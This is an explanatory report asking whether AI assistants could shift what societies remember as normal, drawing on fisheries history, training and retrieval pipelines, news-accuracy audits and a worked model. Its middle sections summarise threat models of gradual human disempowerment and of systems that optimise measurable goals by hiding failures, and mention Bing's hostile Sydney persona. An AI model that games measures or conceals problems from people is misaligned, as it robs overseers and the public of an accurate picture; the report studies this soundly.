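# Can AI shift what a society remembers as normal?

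## What is a shifting baseline?

A baseline is the past state that people treat as normal and compare the present with. A shifting baseline is a change in what they treat as normal, which makes a long-run change look smaller than it was. The term comes from fisheries science. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly (1995) described how each generation in his field took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there. Stocks had shrunk further by the time the next generation started, and it treated those smaller stocks as normal.

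A baseline can shift even when every scientist counts accurately. Suppose that three generations of scientists each correctly report a decline of 30%. The stock has then lost about two thirds of its original size, but no one has reported a loss of more than 30%. Jones et al. (2015), in *Early evidence of the impact of preindustrial fishing on fish stocks*, credit Pauly's one-page essay with helping to establish a new discipline, marine historical ecology, whose practitioners use old documents to find out what used to live in the sea.

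AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now raise the same worry. They are built on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. People ask them what happened, how common something used to be, and whether things have got worse. Whether the answers could shift what a society takes as normal depends on what exactly would have to shift.

### Change, memory and record

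The actual change, the remembered baseline and the baseline record are easy to confuse. The actual change is what happened in the world, such as the difference between how many cod there were and how many there are now. The remembered baseline is what people believe the earlier state was, whether they lived through it or learned about it from parents, teachers and newspapers. Collective memory is the broader term for what members of a group share as their past. The baseline record is a dated document, dataset or archived page that shows how things stood at an earlier time. A remembered baseline can shift even if the world hasn't changed, and the world can change a great deal while nobody reads the record of its earlier state.

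Most of the evidence on shifting baselines concerns memory. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) gathered 73 studies that compared what older and younger people, or experienced and inexperienced people, thought the local environment used to be like or how much they thought it had changed. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear direction, and in 55 of those the older people held the higher baseline. This pattern appeared in 22 of 23 measures for depleted natural resources, mostly fisheries, and in 24 of 31 for climate.

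That count is lopsided, but Soga and Gaston scored each measure only by its direction, ignoring its size and statistical significance. They also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no age gap never published the result. Every study compared age groups at a single moment, so none tracked whether a population's baseline fell over decades.

A bigger problem for this report's question is that most of the studies lacked precise information about past conditions. Older people may remember a richer environment because it was richer, or because they remember it as better than it was. Soga and Gaston think this second effect was small, since nearly all the studies come from places where the environment really was deteriorating. That is a decent argument that people remember the direction of change correctly, but a weak one that they remember its size correctly. A fisher who has lived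 through a real decline can still describe it as twice as large as it was, and only a record of past conditions can show whether that happened.

### Cod on the Scotian Shelf

Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues (2005), in *The history of ocean resources*, used such a record, the logbooks of schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts. The schooners fished for cod on the Scotian Shelf, a group of fishing banks south of Nova Scotia, and a nearly complete run of their logbooks survives for 1852 to 1859. The logkeepers wrote down position and catch every day. They also noted the vessels they spoke to at sea, often with a rough figure for the other boat's catch to date, so the logs of 326 Beverly vessels also contain some information about 1,313 others.

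Historians have good reason to trust these figures, because nobody stood to gain from a false entry. Each fisherman was paid by the number of fish he landed, merchants bought the catch by dried weight, and the federal subsidy depended on the size of the vessel. When two boats met at sea and both logs survive, historians can also compare the entries.

A depletion calculation estimates the size of a stock from logbooks. If a fleet's catch rate halves after it has taken two million fish, and the catch rate is proportional to the number of fish present, there were about four million at the start. In symbols, I = k(N₀ − C), where I is the catch rate, N₀ the starting number of fish, C the number removed so far and k a constant. Rosenberg and colleagues fitted a version that also allows for natural deaths and the young fish that replace them.

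The Beverly catch rate, in fish per day per ton of vessel, fell by more than half in those seven years. In June 1852 the crew of eight on the *Betsy & Eliza* landed more than 1,000 cod in one day with handlines. In May 1859 the captain of the *Dorado* put out 1,000 hooks and caught 130 fish. The fall is unlikely to be instrument drift (a change in a measuring tool that shows up as a change in the thing measured). Handlining from the deck remained the usual method, and the few crews that tried long lines with many hooks would have pushed the catch rate up.

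From all this, Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that there were 1.26 million tonnes of cod in 1852. Canadian government scientists put the 1980s peak at nearly 300,000 tonnes, and when Rosenberg and colleagues wrote, the total was below 50,000. That was about a sixth of the 1980s peak and about 4% of the 1852 stock. A scientist who began work at the 1980s peak could have measured the stock accurately from then on and still missed nearly four fifths of the loss since 1852.

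The 1852 estimate depends on its assumptions. Raising the natural death rate by half lowers it to 947,000 tonnes, and assuming a lower rate of reproduction raises it by 54%, but neither change brings it close to 300,000. The estimate also fits a different kind of calculation by Myers and colleagues, who used late twentieth-century data to estimate in 2001 that these waters could support 1.15 million tonnes of unfished cod. The logbooks therefore corrected the habit of treating the largest stock in recent memory as a healthy one, but did not overturn modern fisheries science as a whole.

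The record also has gaps. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no comparable logs from Nova Scotia's inshore boats, and no logs survive for most of the vessels the Beverly men met. The fishery was not in a natural state in 1852 either, since commercial fishing in the area goes back to at least 1539. A dated record describes one point in time, and people still have to argue about whether to aim for it.

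### When a shift is not a loss

That argument is why the word "shift" does not by itself mean "loss". In debates over the cod stocks further south, on Georges Bank and in the Gulf of Maine, many people argued that the levels of the 1980s should count as fully rebuilt. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, this contradicted basic cod biology, which pointed to a higher level. Anyone who thought the sea had never held more cod than it did in the 1980s was wrong.

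But someone else may know the 1852 figure and still choose a lower target because they think the ecosystem has changed too much to go back. Soga and Gaston accept that returning some ecosystems to their original state may be impossible, so this would be a reasonable revision. And a fishing town that accepts a smaller stock to keep its boats working has made a choice about values. The logbooks can't prove that choice wrong, but they do show how much of the earlier stock the town is giving up.

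Some revisions to a baseline also make people more demanding. In February 2024 the European Union set a limit of 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for workers, and levels that older rules had tolerated became a reason to act. In this case, a person who still uses the old baseline is mistaken. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found a language model making this mistake in *LLMLagBench*. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, about factory workers with 15 micrograms, it applied older, less protective American standards without expressing doubt.

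### How an AI assistant composes an answer about the past

Suppose somebody asks an assistant whether the cod on the Scotian Shelf are in good shape. The answer passes through several stages, and each one filters out some of the material.

The model's answers depend on its training data, the text it learned from before anyone used it, unless it looks something up. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. The text came from Common Crawl (a public collection of web pages), OpenAI's own crawler, partnerships with other organisations, users' conversations where their settings allow it, and text that earlier models wrote. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus physical texts that the company acquired.

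Much selection has already happened by this point. Website owners can block the crawlers, and both companies say their crawlers respect paywalls and passwords. Both companies then filter out some pages, and OpenAI filters for quality, safety and duplication, among other things. OpenAI collected pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, but a page collected in 2020 may contain a text from 1852 if somebody had put it online. When Rosenberg and colleagues used the Beverly logbooks, the logbooks were in boxes in a federal archive in Waltham, Massachusetts. Neither company's summary shows how much of the text was written in each decade.

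Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts text well, rather than storing these texts as a library would. The model therefore tends to retain a figure that appears on thousands of pages better than one that appears in a single article.

A model's training data end at a cutoff date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports developer-stated cutoffs ranging from June 2024 to June 2026. The review found no stated date for several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. Even when the cutoff is stated, the model's knowledge becomes less reliable in the months before it. Anthropic's *Models overview* at one time gave July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but January 2025 as the date through which its knowledge was most reliable.

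The slope can be much longer than that. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the event dates at which the answers got worse. Anthropic had stated a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the drop came in September 2023, most of a year before the stated cutoff, and the model itself gave its cutoff as September 2021. Newer models have since replaced both, and for the newest ones *Beyond Passing Tests* gives only the developers' stated cutoffs, without such measurements. If the pattern holds, what a model treats as the present can be a year or two behind its stated cutoff.

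After this first round of training, developers tune the model. Anthropic (2026) says this stage was meant to make Claude Sonnet 5.5 an effective assistant that behaves in line with the company's constitution, a document that sets out the values Claude should have. Tuning affects what information a model offers unprompted, how much it qualifies its answers and when it declines to answer. So does the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer can add to each conversation.

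Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of political requests. The model acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases with no added instructions, and in 60.2% on claude.ai, where the system prompt instructs it to engage with different viewpoints even-handedly. This is weak evidence about accounts of the past, because the requests were not about history and another Claude model graded the responses. But it does suggest that instructions the user did not write can affect whether a response includes opposing views.

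System prompts can supply facts too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that they can contain information from after a model's training cutoff, as can the user preference data that developers collect late in the process. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces an example in *Quoting Claude Opus 5 system prompt*. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The prompt describes these events and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Unless the model searches the web, its only source on these events is a notice written by Anthropic, one of the parties involved.

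Many assistants search for documents when asked a question so that the answer can draw on them, which is called retrieval. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may determine automatically whether a question calls for a search. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model can fail to detect that a question depends on the date. When ChatGPT does search, it typically rewrites the question into one or more narrower queries for outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, which warns that the results can be incomplete or outdated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, adds that content also comes directly from partner publishers.

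The user asked only whether the Scotian Shelf cod were in good shape, so how that question is rewritten as a search query can affect which records turn up. A query for the latest trend could well lead to official stock assessments, and the biomass series that Rosenberg and colleagues took from such assessments begins in 1970. A query for the history of the stock could lead to the logbooks.

Then the assistant must summarize the documents in a few sentences. Suppose it had found the 2005 article the year it came out. It could have answered that the stock had recovered slightly under strict rules, that it was at a sixth of its 1980s peak, or that it was at 4% of its 1852 level. Any of these answers would have passed a fact-check, but each gives the reader a different idea of how much cod is normal.

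## How could AI move the baseline it is used to check?

If an assistant compares today's cod only with the 1980s, it misleads one reader. For a whole society to lose sight of a long decline, much more has to go wrong. The argument that AI could bring this about has five premises:

1. People consult AI about the present and the past.
2. AI accounts depart from the record in a consistent direction.
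3. These departures lodge in people's memory.
4. Original records become scarcer, or people reach them only through AI.
5. The tools that researchers use to measure change drift as well.

The direction of an assistant's errors matters because random errors would largely cancel out over millions of answers. For a baseline to shift in Pauly's sense, its accounts must make the past look more like the present than it was. An assistant that romanticised the past would instead make people believe in a bigger decline than the real one.

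The argument has a strong conclusion, that a slow change could become undetectable, and a weak one, that it would become harder, slower or more expensive to detect.

The strong conclusion needs all five premises to hold. A historian with one box of readable logbooks would be able to refute it, which is roughly what happened with the cod. If AI accounts don't alter what people remember, those who lived through the change can still describe it. If the measuring tools stay stable, each year's reading becomes a baseline for later years, even where older records have vanished.

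The weak conclusion, that detection gets harder, requires much less than the strong one. It holds if people consult slanted accounts and remember them, even if every archive stays open, because most people never visit one. Lost records or drifting tools would each be enough too. AI need not cause either, since link rot (web addresses no longer leading to their original pages) is older than ChatGPT. Evidence for the weak conclusion therefore does little to support the strong one.

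Several authors have argued for parts of this, mostly with other worries in mind. None of the works below argues for all five premises.

### One answer in place of many

In *The Right to Be Remembered*, Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) argue that people who learn about the past from a language model are less able, or less inclined, to compare alternatives than those who use a search engine, because the model typically returns a single answer rather than a ranked list of sources. Retrieval only partly corrects the models' bias towards whatever is common in their training data, because it can't fetch what nobody has digitised and indexed. Users rarely notice what is missing, because the answer reads smoothly. The three authors expect people with little digital presence to drop out of collective memory over time, and prominent people to take up more of it.

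They cite a 2017 analysis of 496,665 articles from 1966 to 2015 in PubMed, a database of medical research, as evidence of uneven access. Only about 40% had a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps software find an article. By 2015, 89–97% of articles from western countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom had one, but almost none from Russia, Ukraine and Thailand did. This suggests that software can find some countries' research much more easily than others'. However, the articles without a DOI were still in PubMed, and the count doesn't show what a language model would answer.

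Zhavoronkov and colleagues describe a slant that favours the prominent over the obscure. This would shift the baseline only where it also favours the present over the past, which happens when the older record is the more obscure one, as with the Beverly logbooks. Many old events are famous, however, and for those the same slant would protect the baseline.

The slant might also differ between groups. According to *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), AI could filter information for small groups or individuals, which could split people into "small epistemic niches". A society would then have several baselines instead of one shared baseline that had shifted. People who disagree about the past at least have a reason to look it up, unless they no longer share a source they trust.

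### How a slant could stick

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in many small steps, without a sudden AI takeover. It borrows from evolutionary theory to explain how culture, including beliefs and values, changes. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear. AI could take over creating, spreading and selecting ideas. Ideas that AI systems easily understand and transmit would then have an advantage, whether or not they are good for people. AI-generated material also ends up in training data, so this advantage could grow.

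Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became part of the training data of later models. The researchers report that a few lines of prompting could draw similar behaviour out of unrelated models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. So a pattern from one AI system can spread to others, but this isn't evidence that it changes what people believe about the past. Kulveit and colleagues do expect that people might rely on AI for news and analysis, and call such an outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself". Their argument doesn't depend on memory or on the loss of archives.

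In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) describe four stages by which a phrase from a language model becomes normal usage. The model generates the phrase, people select it, they take it up in their own work and talk, and it persists because institutions keep using it. This process depends on people adopting the phrase, so it can happen even if no developer ever trains a model on AI-written text.

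Most experiments cover only the early stages. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that studies of AI-assisted writing usually measure effects within a single session or a limited sample, which don't show when a whole community's usage changes. But they cite a preprint which found that words typical of language models have become more frequent in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. Changing what people think was normal in 1990 is a much bigger step than changing their vocabulary.

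Showing that AI has shifted a baseline requires comparing what people believe now with what the same people would have believed without AI. This is a demanding standard, and it makes the claim hard to test. Fisheries scientists were losing track of past fish stocks long before chatbots existed, so a baseline that slips after 2022 isn't by itself evidence that AI moved it.

### When the measure changes its meaning

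In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning advances easily measured goals faster than hard-to-measure ones, because it makes trial and error far more powerful. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, for example, can try many messages and keep whichever works. But trial and error can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants.

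A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Christiano expects that optimizing for lower reported crime would eventually lead to the second approach.

If AI changed people's willingness to report crime, crime statistics would be subject to instrument drift. The figures would still be dated and the column headings would stay the same, but later figures would reflect that willingness as much as the amount of crime. A researcher could have an intact baseline record and still get the trend wrong.

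Christiano goes further, suggesting that legislation optimized to look helpful could end up "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems", and that there may be no "discrete point" at which a consensus recognises that things have gone wrong. The errors may also lean in one direction, because looking prosperous is one of the goals of his imagined system.

His scenario stops just short of the strong conclusion. Many ordinary people in it sense that something has gone wrong, while the educated elite argue about whether it has, so people lack agreement more than clues. He also accepts that people will be able to fix bad measures for a while, so the scenario depends on the fixes eventually becoming too hard for human reasoning. He offers no data on when that would happen.

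Kulveit and colleagues describe a different measurement problem. For many of the systems they discuss, they write, "we lack external reference points" for judging how well these serve human interests. Nobody ever recorded a baseline, so the obvious response is to start now. They suggest tracking how much widely consumed content is made by humans and how complex legislation becomes. Records begun today could serve as a baseline in 2040, provided that nobody changes the definitions without saying so.

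Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might stand by while all this happened. Companies that profit from replacing people, for instance, would also use their wealth to shape public opinion and policy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedback loops that make the danger worse. In his view, real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it, and any of this can slow or reverse a trend.

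The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who say that people can deliberately steer culture through education, criticism and moderation, but expect AI to weaken that control. The objection works better against some parts of the baseline argument than others. People can't organise against a decline they haven't noticed. But they can notice that assistants give one-sided answers or that old web pages are disappearing, and they can protect the records without knowing which decline those records will later reveal.

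### A worked example

The following model is this report's own illustration. Its values are chosen for easy arithmetic, and none of them comes from a measurement.

A quantity, say a fish stock, starts at 100 and falls by 2 a year. People see the present level correctly, but their memory of the earlier level is soft. Each year the remembered baseline moves 30% of the way towards what their sources say was normal. The sources give weight w to the original record, which stays at 100, and weight 1 − w to the present level. In symbols:

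- actual level: L(t) = 100 − 2t
- what sources say was normal: S(t) = 100w + (1 − w)L(t)
- remembered baseline: M(t + 1) = M(t) + 0.3 × (S(t) − M(t)), with M(0) = 100

The perceived fall is M − L. Suppose w = 0, so the sources treat the present as normal. After one year the stock is at 98 and people still remember 100. During the next year their baseline moves 30% of the way to 98, reaching 99.4, while the stock drops to 96. They perceive a fall of 3.4 when the true fall is 4. This gap starts small but grows every year.

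| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fall | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Perceived fall, w = 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Perceived fall, w = 0.5 | 13.2 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| Perceived fall, w = 0.1 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Perceived fall, w = 0 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

With w = 0, the perceived fall levels off just below 7. The remembered level then drops by 2 a year, as fast as the stock itself, so people see the same modest fall however far the stock sinks. With any w above zero, the perceived fall keeps growing, though at w = 0.1 it grows only a tenth as fast as the true one. Even a little contact with the original record therefore lets people see that the decline is continuing, though they still underestimate it.

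The result is sensitive to the 30% figure, which represents the assumption that AI accounts become part of what people remember. If the remembered baseline moved only 10% a year, people with w = 0 would perceive a fall of about 18 after 20 years. At w = 1 the rate makes no difference, because memory and sources already match.

The model leaves out instrument drift, but it is easy to add. Suppose the gauge for the present level reads too high, by an error that grows by 1 a year. After 20 years it shows 80 when the stock is at 60, so even people with perfect access to the original record see a fall of only 20. If the error grows by 2 a year, they see no fall.

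People who worry about AI and people who welcome it could both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about whether AI lowers or raises w. After 20 years, each change of 0.1 in w changes the perceived fall by about 3.3. If w was 0.5 before AI, a drop to 0.4 would reduce the perceived fall from 23 to 20, and a rise to 0.6 would increase it to almost 27.

### Why w could rise

Arguably, w was very low to begin with. Baselines slipped even among the professional fisheries scientists Pauly described, and almost nobody went to Waltham to read schooner logs. An AI assistant can give the 1852 cod estimate to anyone who asks, in seconds and in their own language. To raise w, it only has to be more reliable than what people would otherwise have used, which is often their own memory and a few headlines. It could leave out the old figure half the time and still do this. In the model, going from w = 0.1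 to w = 0.5 more than doubles the perceived fall after 20 years.

AI might also help where human memory is weakest, because a new language model can learn from the writing of many earlier generations. Readers can ask an assistant what a "recovery" is being compared with, which they can't do with a newspaper article. Archives have begun to offer assistants that take questions in ordinary language, according to *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*. If such tools work well, people could check a baseline that previously took a historian months to reconstruct.

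Hoskins (2024), in *AI and memory*, supports both sides. He argues that generative AI "untethers" the past from the present, because it can produce a past that nobody experienced or remembered. But he also describes the digital traces of billions of people as the largest record of the human past ever accumulated, and thinks that generative AI has made it usable. Older media decayed, which helped societies forget, but he argues that AI offers new ways to overcome forgetting.

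Both effects could occur together, with people seeing more of the original record and more invented material. The record Hoskins has in mind is also recent, since he dates the great change in media and memory to the 2010s. It could raise w a lot for questions about 2015 but very little for questions about 1852. The first well-documented digital decade might even become the new default for "normal", much as the 1980s did for cod.

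Nobody has settled by observation whether AI can shift what a society remembers as normal. According to *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of how AI applications represent Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, the long-term consequences for individual and collective remembrance "remain unclear".

An assistant's effect on what people remember as normal depends a lot on what it offers without being asked. Someone who already suspects a long decline will ask about 1852 and may well get a good answer, but a person who thinks the 1980s were normal has no reason to ask. If the assistant mentions the logbooks only on request, that person's baseline will stay where it was.

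## How many people get news from AI, and how accurate is it?

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people globally get news from an AI chatbot in a given week, up from 7% in 2025. In the youngest age group the figure is 17%, compared with 15% of under-25s the year before. The Reuters Institute's 2026 report drew on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, only 1% of whom called AI their main source of news. The growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Chatbot use for news isn't rising in the UK and the US, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

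Most of these users already follow the news closely. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with only 7% of people who check the news once a day. So the people who get the most news from AI also tend to have the most other sources to compare it with.

Many more people use AI for something other than news. An earlier Reuters Institute survey of six countries found that 34% of people used generative AI every week in 2025, up from 18% in 2024. The baseline argument depends on the share of people who ask AI about the past, which neither survey measured. That share is probably higher than 10%, since a student who asks for help with an essay on the Great Depression doesn't count as a news user, but lower than 34%.

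Neither figure includes people who never open a chatbot but read the AI summary above Google's search results. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (a Polish article on how AI distorts the news), writes that outsiders don't know exactly how often Google shows AI answers. The experts she cites estimate that they appear in about 20% of results on average, and close to 50% on some topics.

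### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

People who read a summary may still go on to the source. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news at all, so nearly half of those users say they always or often click through. They may overstate how often they do, so traffic data are better evidence.

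Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how traffic to Wikipedia changed when Google began showing AI summaries by default in its American search results in May 2024. They compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, because Google did not yet show the summaries by default in Germany.

The average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before the change and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. But visits to the German versions also fell, by 10.8%, and Google's summaries can't have caused that. If visits to the English articles had also fallen by 10.8%, the average would have been about 3,764. The actual figure was 5.45% lower, a difference Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute to the summaries. The same comparison with French articles gives 4.82%. The researchers estimate the total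 loss at about 100 million visits a month.

The effect on people who saw a summary was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a two-week experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which the summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results. The data end in December 2024, so they don't cover how people use later versions of the summaries.

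This loss matters more to the baseline argument than the news figures do, because people go to Wikipedia for background. A reader who stops at the summary sees only the comparison it contains, while the full article might have a table going back a century. Still, a 5% loss is far from a situation in which people learn about the past only through AI.

### What the broadcasters found

The largest study of how well AI assistants report the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and 271 journalists rated more than 3,000 responses. The main results come from 2,709 responses to a common set of 30 questions.

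The organisers started with questions people had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". From a long list, they kept the ones that the most broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty or trying to trick the assistants. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test.

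The journalists rated each response on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the response separates opinion from fact
- whether it adds opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
- whether it gives enough context for a non-expert

A response could have no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the response. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader.

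By this standard, 45% of responses had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The share with any significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, but the study was not designed to compare countries, and some raters may have been stricter than others.

The table shows the share of each assistant's responses with a significant issue. The percentages for facts and context come from the counts in the report's appendix, and the facts column leaves out misquotations.

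| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall, but it had the fewest serious factual errors. Its 76% mostly reflects missing, wrong or uncheckable sources. Missing sources make an answer hard to check, but they don't by themselves give readers a false picture of the world. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34% instead of 45%.

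The broadcasters used the free versions with default settings between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity did not offer a choice of model. By October 2025, when the report came out, OpenAI had moved free users to a version of GPT-5.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first round, published in February 2025. In that round, DW reports, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. In the BBC's ratings alone, the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The samples were small (362 and 237 responses). The BBC had also moved from paid versions of three assistants to free ones, which makes the improvement more impressive, but the organisers had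 to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle less well.

In January 2026 Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, presented a repeat of the study. The results were close to those from other countries, according to Markowska, writing for the organisation.

### Do the broadcasters have an interest in the result?

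Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for the same audience. In their report, the EBU and BBC ask for more control over their content, more prominent links to it and attention from regulators. For the study, each broadcaster's journalists judged how assistants treated their own employer.

The publicity shows this interest most clearly. According to the headline of the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), assistants do this "45% of the time". But the 45% includes responses whose only serious fault was a missing link to a source, and a correct answer without a link doesn't misrepresent the news.

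The ratings are harder to dismiss. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written a response, and project teams checked that there was evidence for every significant issue, which could only lower the number of issues counted. Many of the errors are also obvious. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each gave at least one broadcaster a response naming Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's response also included the date of his death.

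A more serious weakness is that nobody rated journalists' work in the same way. EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organisations sometimes make errors of this type, but they give no rate, noting instead that newsrooms have procedures for correcting mistakes. Those procedures matter for accountability, but they don't show whether typical news articles would do better than the assistants' 45%. A blind rating of journalists' and assistants' answers mixed together could have settled this.

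A later test compared chatbots with search engines rather than journalists. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Each question was based on a false story that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries.

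On average, the chatbots corrected the story about three quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, but AI summaries on search pages did worse than both. NPR had taken part in the EBU study and shares the other broadcasters' commercial interests, so its favourable result for chatbots is some evidence that those interests don't determine the findings.

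### Accuracy on the day's news

Academics without a stake in broadcasting have found both high accuracy and serious weaknesses. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, tested six chatbots that could search the web on each day's news from 9 to 22 February 2026. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to turn articles from six regional BBC News services into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about specific details.

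Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, but Suzgun and colleagues estimate any resulting advantage at about one percentage point.

Multiple choice makes the task easier. When Suzgun and colleagues tried both formats on one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% with five options to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because people don't usually give a chatbot answers to choose from. The study doesn't show whether a person with a search engine would have done better, because the team couldn't test human readers alongside the models in real time.

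When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always read it correctly. More than 70% of errors occurred because the chatbot's search found nothing useful or found a different source on the same topic. For instance, a Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, while English sources put them at 10–12%, and the chatbots answered from the English ones. On Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi outlet. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other services, though the team ran all its searches from American servers, which may have favoured English pages.

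Chatbots did worst on questions that contained a false detail. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, and one answer choice was the article's description of the nine victims. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these questions. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The test covered only 100 English questions per model, and Suzgun and colleagues treat it as a test of the models' limits rather than a measure of everyday use.

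A shifted baseline can enter a question in the same way. Someone who thinks of the 1980s as normal might ask how Canada kept its cod at their natural level until then. An assistant could correct the premise, or it could accept it and explain fishing policy. NPR's result gives some hope that it would correct the premise, but fact-checkers had already dealt with the false stories NPR used. They are less likely to have checked a baseline that nearly everyone shares, so the results of Suzgun and colleagues are probably the better guide.

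The EBU and Stanford studies predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and the BBC's figures improved quickly, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The same kinds of error may persist, though, because a better model doesn't help much if the search finds the wrong page.

### Why direction matters more than the error rate

Suppose many people ask an assistant how far the cod stock has fallen. Each answer combines a slant that all the answers share with a scattered error that is as often too high as too low. If the scattered errors are independent, their average over n answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When they are typically 20 percentage points, their average over 10,000 answers is typically about 0.2 points. Averaging does not reduce a shared slant of 5 points, however many people ask.

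Scattered errors also do harm, because each reader is left with a wrong number. The errors cancel out only to the extent that people compare what they were told or act on something like an average view.

AI assistants' errors are also less independent than those of thousands of separate newspapers, because a few companies' models answer so many of the questions. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong substitutions in the models of all four companies they tested. An error that might have appeared in only one newspaper can therefore be repeated in many assistants' answers.

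The EBU and BBC counted problems but didn't record whether the errors tended in a particular direction. Suzgun and colleagues measured one consistent bias, towards English-language sources, and otherwise scored answers as right or wrong. Neither team tested whether wrong answers about the past are too close to present conditions. Testing this would require asking, for example, how common child labour was in 1950 and checking whether the wrong answers tend towards today's level.

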